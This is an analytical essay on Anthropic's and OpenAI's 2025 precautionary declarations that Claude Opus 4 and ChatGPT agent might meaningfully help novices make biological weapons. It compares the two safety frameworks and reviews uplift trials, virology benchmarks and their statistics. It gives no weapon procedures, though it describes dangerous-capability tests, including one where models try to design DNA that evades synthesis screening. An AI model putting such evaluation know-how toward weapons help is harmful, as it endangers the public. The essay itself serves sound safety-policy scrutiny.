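# The 2025 declarations that released AI models might help novices make biological weapons

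## How Anthropic and OpenAI defined a biological risk threshold

In May 2025 the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a large language model, under stricter protections than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI took a similar step over biological and chemical weapons with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for a user. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was that capable. Anthropic called its decision a "precautionary, provisional action" in its *System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" of the ability its threshold described.

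Both statements are precautionary declarations, in which a developer applies the safeguards for a certain level of danger without having established that its model reached that level. How much one can infer from such a declaration depends on how the company had defined the level beforehand and what it had committed to do if the tests were inconclusive.

### Two voluntary policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) governed Claude Opus 4. This version took effect on 14 May 2025; the company had published the first in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic names a dangerous ability in advance and promises not to deploy a model with that ability until certain protections are in place. It calls the level of ability a capability threshold and groups the protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which includes training a model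 to refuse dangerous requests and defending it against opportunistic thieves.

ASL-3 has stricter requirements for both deployment and security. The deployed model must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic must protect the model's weights from criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and most other attackers less capable than a state that targets Anthropic specifically. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who had them could run the model without any safeguards. Both requirements apply when a model reaches CBRN-3, a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected it to require an ASL-4 standard, which the company had not yet written.

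Anthropic's own staff assess its models. One team tests the model and writes a report, a separate team criticises the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If they choose to deploy the model, they first share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults. If a model needs ASL-3 protections that are not ready, Anthropic may run it under interim measures that give the same assurance. If that is impossible, the policy calls for withdrawing the model or, if the security of its weights is the problem, deleting them.

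OpenAI's counterpart, the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), tracks three areas (biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve AI) and sets two thresholds in each. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI may not release such a model to outside users until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must also tighten its security. A model has Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promised to halt development of any such model until it had determined which safeguards would be sufficient.

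OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Both policies were voluntary. Anthropic linked its own to pledges that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023 and to a further set of commitments in 2024, but it wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the text. It did so in February 2026, in what Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate. OpenAI reserved a similar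 right, provided it said so publicly, did not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stayed more protective than the competitor. OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements.

### The two definitions side by side

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High |
|---|---|---|
| Person helped | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors: anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" |
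| Weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Task | Create or obtain the weapon, and deploy it | Create the threat |
| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" the person to succeed |
| Baseline | Online resources at the level of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Time and money | Funding and up to one year | Not specified |

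Anthropic and OpenAI based their definitions on roughly the same fear, but the definitions differ enough that a model could cross one company's threshold and stay below the other's.

"Counterfactual" assistance means help beyond what the person could have managed anyway, so it depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the world of 2021, before the public had chatbots such as ChatGPT, while Anthropic compares with 2023. Anything that became easier for an amateur between those years counts towards OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, so OpenAI's is easier to cross in this respect. The size of the gap depends on whether Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes that year's chatbots, which the policy leaves unclear. Anthropic's announcement of the ASL-3 protections suggests that it does not, because it described preventing help beyond what is possible without large language models.

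A fixed baseline year is useful because a company that compared each model only with what was available the month before might never find that the threshold had been crossed, even after a long run of small gains. Anthropic said in a footnote that it wanted to know how much risk the current generation of models was creating relative to 2023, but acknowledged that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Researchers cannot give a control group the internet of two years ago.

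Anthropic's threshold, however, covered more kinds of weapons. A model that helped only with a radiological device could cross it. OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research in April 2025, partly because outsiders cannot study nuclear weapons work properly without classified information. The difference mattered little in 2025, because Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons with the largest consequences, such as those that could cause pandemics, and relied on partners for the rest, while OpenAI used its biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons too.

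Both definitions are vaguest about how much help counts. Anthropic conceded that it was uncertain how to choose a threshold, and kept a confidential list of the abilities that would worry it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's wording could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose that one novice in 10,000 would succeed with the tools of the baseline year, and ten in 10,000 would succeed with the model. Most people would call that tenfold increase significant help, but 9,990 novices would still fail, so one could argue in good faith that the model does not "enable" novices to succeed.

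Neither company kept to a single wording. The main text of Anthropic's policy refers to people who create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, but the detailed definition in the appendix says "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so help with one of these might be enough. OpenAI's threshold changed over three months. The April definition concerns known threats and a 2021 baseline. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published in June, restates it without the word "known" or the baseline. In July, in the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave its "defined threshold" as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". If "severe" has the same meaning as in the framework, this condition is more demanding than the April one, because a person can produce a small quantity of a known agent without being able to injure thousands with it. I would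 not conclude much from a paraphrase in a system card, but OpenAI used this version when it announced its decision.

### What the tests measure

Both thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Suppose a group of science graduates drafts a plan using only a search engine and expert markers give it 20 points out of 100, while a similar group that also has the model scores 40. The uplift is twofold. Scores of 2 and 4 would also give a twofold uplift, so the ratio means little without the scores themselves.

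Anthropic's rule-out tests are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and its rule-in tests that a model is above it. A rule-out test covers something a dangerous model should be able to do, such as answering questions about biological weapons as well as specialists do, so a poor score is reassuring. A rule-in test has to resemble actual weapons development much more closely, and is typically a trial in which people attempt a long task with the model's help. Some tests serve both purposes, with a separate cutoff for each. On a set of multi-step virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything in between as requiring further evaluation.

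Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run. When a model starts to do well on rule-out tests, the company can no longer be confident that the model is safe but has no proof that it is dangerous, and this may remain the case until the slower trials are finished. OpenAI uses different terms for a similar process. It runs automated tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold, then checks what the scores mean through "deep dives", such as probing by experts or laboratory studies.

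Where they can, both companies run these tests on helpful-only models, which are versions trained not to refuse requests. The public version of a chatbot will normally refuse to discuss how to make a biological weapon, so testers cannot learn from its refusal what the model could have explained. Anthropic uses helpful-only models because, under its policy, testers should assume that attackers may trick a model out of its refusals or steal its weights. Even with these models, OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find better prompts or connect it to better tools.

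Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely gets written down, is harder to test. An experienced technician can tell from the look of a culture that something has gone wrong, while a beginner with the same instructions cannot. OpenAI tested for this knowledge with multiple-choice questions whose answers were designed to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and with troubleshooting questions that only people who had tried the procedure could be expected to answer. Such questions can test the tacit knowledge that an expert can put into words, but not manual skill. How much this matters was an open question in 2025. Anthropic reported that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some believed that people overstate it as a barrier, and the company had funded longer studies to find out. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test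 assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

### What happens when the tests do not settle the matter

Under its policy, Anthropic can keep a model at the lower standard, ASL-2, after a full assessment only if it makes a four-part case that the model is safe enough. First, it must map the most likely and most consequential ways people could misuse the model. Second, it must produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacks the skills they would need. Third, it must show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model. Fourth, it must estimate informally whether further training or better techniques will raise the model's test scores before the next round of tests. If Anthropic cannot make this case, it has committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

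The policy therefore requires ASL-3 when a model has reached the threshold or when Anthropic has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. In a footnote, Anthropic allows for "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

Anthropic's policy does not specify how far below the threshold a model must be to count as "sufficiently" far. The 2023 version required a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic dropped it in October 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must therefore use their judgement, and more cautious people in those roles could trigger ASL-3 earlier on the same evidence.

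It is also not entirely clear whether the rule required the decision of May 2025 or only permitted it. In the announcement, Anthropic stated the rule as a requirement, but also described a proactive choice that gave it time to refine the protections before it needed them, under a policy that "allows us to err on the side of caution". A purely elective decision would tell an outsider little about the model. The system card supports the view that the decision was required, since Anthropic reported there that its tests could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities, and under the policy that is enough to make the safeguards mandatory. The company kept the right to remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

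OpenAI had no equivalent rule. After the automated tests, its Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Its closest equivalent to a precautionary clause is a promise to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross the threshold, even before any formal determination, but this does not oblige OpenAI to treat a doubtful model as High. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, it used discretion that its framework allowed, whereas Anthropic's policy already specified how to treat a doubtful model.

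## 2023 to early 2025: from no measurable help to "on the cusp"

On 25 July 2023, almost two years before either declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks in "two to three years", or between July 2025 and July 2026 (Center for AI Policy, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*). He said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialist knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) extended the trend to the systems he expected "in 2-3 years" and saw a substantial risk that they could "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added appropriate safeguards.

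Amodei based the forecast on six months of work by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They had found that 2023 models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He described this work only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so the public could not check it. He extrapolated the rest of the argument from trends in computing. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. Amodei had no comparable trend data for biological ability, and the forecast holds only if models steadily learn the missing steps as computing grows.

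### Two experiments with the models of 2023

In January 2024 two research teams published experiments that compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Neither team found a statistically significant difference.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND, reports an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team worked on one of four scenarios, which involved groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan of attack, with at most 80 hours of work per member, and did no laboratory work.

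Four experts in biology and four in security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that strength in one area could not make up for failure in the other. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

The internet-only teams scored higher on average, at 3.52 against 3.30 for the teams with chatbots. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. None of the plans was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack.

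The chatbots in this study still had their safeguards. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but some of its users lost time getting it to answer and checking what it wrote. The result therefore covers only the help people got from chatbots commercially available in the summer of 2023 while having to work around refusals.

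Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, whose scores varied by much more than the average difference between teams with and without a chatbot. Two of the teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots. Their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15 teams, even though both had a chatbot. They were the study's closest match to the novices in the later thresholds, but no similar team worked without a chatbot, so there is no way to tell from their scores whether it helped them. The third extra team knew chatbots well but had no background in biology, and it got the highest score, 5.24. However, fewer experts marked its plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the team's success to diligent reading of the academic literature.

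OpenAI's experiment was larger and its tasks were shorter. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The biologists used a helpful-only version, while the students used the standard one. Participants had up to five hours to answer five questions, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

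| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts and beginners used different versions of GPT-4, so these figures are not clear evidence that it helped experts more. OpenAI also warned that its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

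### What the null results could show

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that a model gives no help or that the experiment was too small to detect the help it gives. The RAND scores give a standard 95% confidence interval for the models' effect that runs from about 1.2 points of harm to 0.8 points of help. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true gain were at least roughly 1.4 points, on a scale where the average plan scored about 3.4. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a dramatic improvement in planning, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Mouton and colleagues went further and concluded that the models could not assist with planning a biological attack. They acknowledged that their participants' limited expertise or the design of the study could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

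OpenAI had only 25 people in each arm of each group, which it said let it detect only very large effects. Its statistical method made detection even harder. An analyst who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance, and the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% cutoff for statistical significance by the number of comparisons. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If it corrected for all 50 comparisons, the cutoff fell to 0.1%. At that cutoff, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if GPT-4 lifted the average user above almost 90% of the control group.

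In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction. Critics emphasized this, according to Walsh (2024), who reviewed both experiments for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The correction guards against false alarms, which is usually the right priority in a drug trial. But in a test meant to give early warning of a weapon, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI pointed out. I think the critics had the stronger argument. The gain among biologists was modest evidence of real help, and anyone who read only the headline result, "not significant", would have missed it.

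The scoring in OpenAI's study may also have hidden some of GPT-4's help with later steps. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps in that part of the answer, so, as Walsh noted, someone who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who had found nothing useful.

Other limits could make a chatbot look more dangerous than it was. Both experiments measured the quality of people's written answers, not whether they could make a weapon. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already online, and inferred that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be the obstacle. Mouton and colleagues noted that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded in one database over the previous 50 years involved a biological weapon, and that the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

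Neither experiment contradicted Amodei, who had also described the 2023 models as unreliable, and neither showed how quickly later models would improve. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models trained to reason at length before answering. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reported that OpenAI had found they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI rated them Medium for CBRN risk, one level below High.

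### The Virology Capabilities Test

By then the written tests that developers used to track models' biological knowledge were losing their value, because they could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In early 2023 models had mostly scored below human experts on these tests, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models soon passed the experts and approached perfect scores. In April 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, an attempt at a harder test.

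Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. They left out explicitly hazardous material and focused on practical knowledge that could serve either legitimate research or misuse. Many questions include a picture because much of this work depends on judging results by eye. In the 279-question version that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, 172 questions cannot be answered without the picture. Each question presents several statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting all the correct statements and no incorrect ones.

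Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The pictures in some questions do not seem to explain the experts' low average, since the experts scored 21.1% on questions without pictures.

Strict marking also explains part of the model's lead over the experts. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert will get the whole question right only 24% of the time. With 85% accuracy on each statement, that rises to 44%. A model with twice an expert's score may therefore be only moderately better at judging individual claims, and an expert who scores 22% can still be judging most statements correctly. The comparison is still striking because a novice with a failing experiment could not normally consult a specialist.

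Models had outscored the experts before the test became public. Anthropic had early access to the test, and its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported in February 2025 that both that model and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were above the human baseline. Anthropic's own baseline came from experts who answered a subset of the questions and did well only in their narrow fields. Anthropic would treat the result as a sign of danger only if a model consistently matched experts across all the fields.

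Researchers disagree about how strongly a high score suggests that a model could help someone make a weapon. The test supplies the question, whereas a novice in the lab must first notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to complete an attack. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) took a more worried view of the models then available than RAND's 2023 study had. They too wanted better tests, ones that covered a model's ability to guide someone through all the key elements of success.

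### The companies' own warnings

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it kept the model under ASL-2 but reported much more help with planning than the experiments of 2023 had found. In two trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a helpful-only version of the model. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% without it and 57% with it.

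Both results are an uplift of about 2.1 times. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times in a real-world trial would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk. It applied the lower limit to these written plans as a cautious substitute. A fivefold uplift was impossible on this test, because with a control group at 24%, even a perfect score would be only 4.2 times as high. Anthropic also treated an average score of 80% among people using the model as a sign of danger. Neither group came near that average, although one employee scored 91%.

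The other evidence was mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on the multi-step virology tasks, which was inconclusive under Anthropic's cutoffs. Deloitte's experts found that the model still made errors that would have stopped a real attempt. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic, which could also draw on a small laboratory pilot from 2024, judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold but said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. After the release, Anthropic decided to give that next model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary.

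The twofold uplift in these trials is hard to compare with RAND's finding of no measurable help 18 months earlier, because the RAND teams used chatbots that refused questions, had weeks to work and faced a different marking scheme. The improvement also may not have begun with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which performed about as well in the planning trials as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released the previous October.

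OpenAI gave its warning in the same month, in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The card covered deep research, a tool that ran on an early version of o3, searched the web in many steps and wrote up what it found. OpenAI said that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. It still rated the tool Medium. This mattered because, under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, the company could deploy a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

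On 16 April, the day after OpenAI published its revised framework, it released the full o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in the models' system card that neither model reached the High threshold. That same month, o3's score on the virology test turned out to be about twice the experts' average. In June, OpenAI publicly repeated that it expected coming models to reach the threshold.

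By the spring of 2025, both companies expected to reach their thresholds around the start of the period Amodei had given, or slightly before. But the thresholds required less than he had forecast. He had spoken of AI that could supply every missing piece, while a model could cross either threshold by giving a novice significant or meaningful help. The table lists the last models that each company placed below its threshold before its declaration or, for Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day.

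| Date | Company | Model | Company's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini | Medium for CBRN |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-2 |
| 25 February 2025 (system card) | OpenAI | Deep research | Medium for CBRN |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 |

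## May 2025: the evidence behind the decision on Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold and could not clearly rule this out, but it did rule out a need for ASL-4. It also kept the option of removing the ASL-3 protections after further tests.

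Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that there was no firm conclusion because models take longer to assess the closer they are to a threshold. Anthropic had decided in advance to apply the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 even without proof that they were required, so outsiders can learn more about the model from its test results than from its ASL-3 label.

### What Anthropic's chief scientist told TIME

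Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, sounded more alarming in an interview with TIME (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said that a user could try to make the kind of virus that causes pandemics, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He also said Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level in Anthropic's trials than Google search and earlier models. But he added that the company was not claiming to know the model was dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

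Kaplan's account matches the system card on the main question, but his example goes further. It describes a finished pandemic virus, whereas every test in the card ends with a written plan, a design or an answer to a question. It also relies on modelling that Anthropic has not published. Kaplan may have meant the probabilistic model that Anthropic mentions in the card as the source of its best estimates of real-world uplift, but Anthropic also writes there that it is "not sure" how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

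"Might be possible" is a weak claim, because even a small probability would make it true. The card supports only the statement that Anthropic lacked the evidence to dismiss the possibility, though a reader of TIME could easily take the phrase for a forecast. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) places AI-assisted biological attacks among low-probability, high-impact scenarios. According to a footnote, Anthropic's staff disagree about the size of the risk and about how well anyone can estimate it.

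### The planning trial

The test closest to the threshold's wording was a planning trial like the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Deloitte again marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days. One group had only the internet. The others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and could use its research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which it reasons for longer before answering. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use it.

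| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Every participant had at least one critical failure, but Anthropic later reported that people with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than people with only the internet.

The Opus 4 group scored 38 percentage points higher than the internet group. Anthropic did not explain the ± sign beside its results. If it means the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) and each group had nine people, the gap is about six times its standard error, far more than chance would normally produce. If it means the standard error of each average, the gap is still about twice its standard error. These results give good support to Kaplan's claim that the model outperformed Google search,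 at least for written plans. His comparison with earlier models is harder to check because Anthropic published only an uplift figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the new rubric, without the underlying scores.

Anthropic also did not report whether it had assigned people to groups at random, or whether the graders knew which plans came from people who had used Claude. Non-random assignment or graders' knowledge of who had used Claude could have inflated the 38-point gap, but neither seems likely to explain all of it. Few companies had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers by a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

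### A result below the line

The uplift from Opus 4 was below 2.8 times, which was still the highest level Anthropic considered acceptable. From a baseline of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times requires a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored 7 points below that. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

One reason may be the small number of participants. Anthropic did not publish a margin of error for the uplift, but a rough one can be reconstructed from its averages, again assuming that ± means the standard deviation and that each group had nine people. The standard error of each group's average is then the standard deviation divided by the square root of nine, or about 4.3 points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. Using the usual approximation for a ratio of two averages, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift from Opus 4 is roughly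 1.7 to 3.6. That range includes the 2.8 line, so the trial could not exclude a true uplift above it. For Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives roughly 1.2 to 2.5, all below the line.

On this reading, the trial ruled out an uplift of 2.8 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, which matches how Anthropic treated the two models. If ± means the standard error instead, the interval for Opus 4 runs from about 0.8 to 7.5, and the one for Sonnet 4 also extends well past 2.8. In that case, the trial would provide very little information about either model's uplift.

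These intervals account only for chance in how people were assigned to groups. The results also depended on the marking scheme. In February Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure fell to 1.53 under a rubric that Deloitte had since updated. That drop of almost 0.6 is more than twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 limit. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, above the limit. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that would have happened, but a limit stated to one decimal place looks too precise for a measure that changes this much when the graders revise their criteria.

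The upper line, an uplift of 5 times, has the same problem as in February, because from a 25% baseline it requires a score of 125%. Anthropic gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define it. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' scores, the Opus 4 group would have needed 105%. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose review of biological tests was published in June 2025, suggested dividing that difference by the score of the group with the model. By that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is the same as an uplift of 5 times and also requires 125%.

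If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the upper line on any of these readings, so the trial could fail to clear a model but could never show that it was dangerous. But "raw uplift" may instead have been loose wording for February's other danger sign, an average score of 80% among people using the model. In that case, a model could have reached the line, and the Opus 4 group scored 17 points below it.

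Even a precise uplift figure would not show how much more likely an actual attempt was to succeed. Suppose that making a weapon took five steps, and that the trial scores were the chances of getting each step right. Someone with a 25% chance at each step would complete all five about once in 1,000 attempts, while someone with a 63% chance would do so about once in ten. An uplift of 2.5 on each step would become an uplift of about 100 for the whole task. But if there were also a sixth step that no beginner could manage with or without a chatbot, such as a laboratory technique, both people would fail every time and there would be no uplift. Rubric scores are not probabilities, so these calculations do not estimate the real uplift. They do show why Anthropic could be fairly sure that Opus 4 had improved people's plans and still not know whether it had enabled them to make a weapon.

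### The other tests

Anthropic ran several other tests for the ASL-3 threshold, with mixed results. The table compares the main results with the cutoffs Anthropic had set.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.8 rules it in | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long-form virology task 2 | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
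| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Behind Sonnet 4 on three | Near human level on three | Human level or better on three |
| DNA screening test | Complete the whole task for at least one agent | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed | Similar to Sonnet 4 | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm | Substantially more risk in some areas |

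The strongest result against Opus 4 came from the long-form virology tasks. In these tests, a model works as an agent and uses software tools to try to complete a long sequence of subtasks involved in acquiring a dangerous virus. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the threshold Anthropic had set for ruling ASL-3 in. Taken literally, this meant the model had a dangerous ability, but Anthropic said only that the results on the two tasks increased its level of concern, and it continued to describe the model's status as undetermined.

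There were reasons to interpret both scores cautiously, because each reflects five attempts. The first is the best of the five, and the second, in the usual meaning of Anthropic's label for it, counts a success if any of the five succeeds. An expert can pick out the attempt that worked, but a beginner may not be able to. Anthropic made this argument about another of its biology tests, where it preferred the average score because an attacker could not check which answers were right. If each of the five attempts had the same independent chance of success, a score of 0.72 would correspond to a chance of only about 22% per attempt. Counting the best attempt errs towards caution, which is sensible when the aim is to show that a model is safe, but it makes a high score less convincing as proof of danger.

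The improvement was also narrower than the totals suggest. Anthropic traced most of it to the part of each task on designing molecular sequences, rather than the part on laboratory protocols. Better design work on a computer is less useful to a novice whose main difficulty is working in the lab.

The scores are not comparable with the 69.7% that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its virology tasks in February, because either the tasks or the scoring had changed by May. Anthropic found in May that Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two tasks, slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the older model must have scored below 69.7% on both.

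Scores on the knowledge questions showed no sign of progress over three releases. Deloitte's staff had written 33 questions about biological weapons, and in the summer of 2024 people at three levels of expertise had answered them to provide a baseline. The most expert group had doctorates in the relevant fields. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model had matched or beaten these experts on 27 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The one-question difference is too small to matter, particularly since Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

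That is a little surprising because uplift in the planning trial rose from 1.53 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53 with Opus 4. Both results would make sense if Opus 4 helped people mostly by handling long tasks and using tools better, and only slightly by knowing more dangerous facts. Anthropic's own summary fits this explanation. The company reported better tool use and more biological knowledge in specific areas, but mixed performance on knowledge related to biological weapons.

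LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers ordinary laboratory biology. Anthropic used four parts of it and set the threshold at human performance on all four. Opus 4 matched human performance on questions about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but scored well below it at interpreting figures. The models had no search or biology software in this round, so the test may understate what they could do with normal tools. The test is also a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI pointed out that the protocol questions require the model to find an error inserted into a published protocol, while a real attacker could look up the correct version.

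Companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. To pass the DNA screening test, which SecureBio created, a model had to produce designs that would work and also get through these checks. All the models met one requirement or the other, but none met both. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had stopped treating that test as informative because its recent models had all beaten the expert average.

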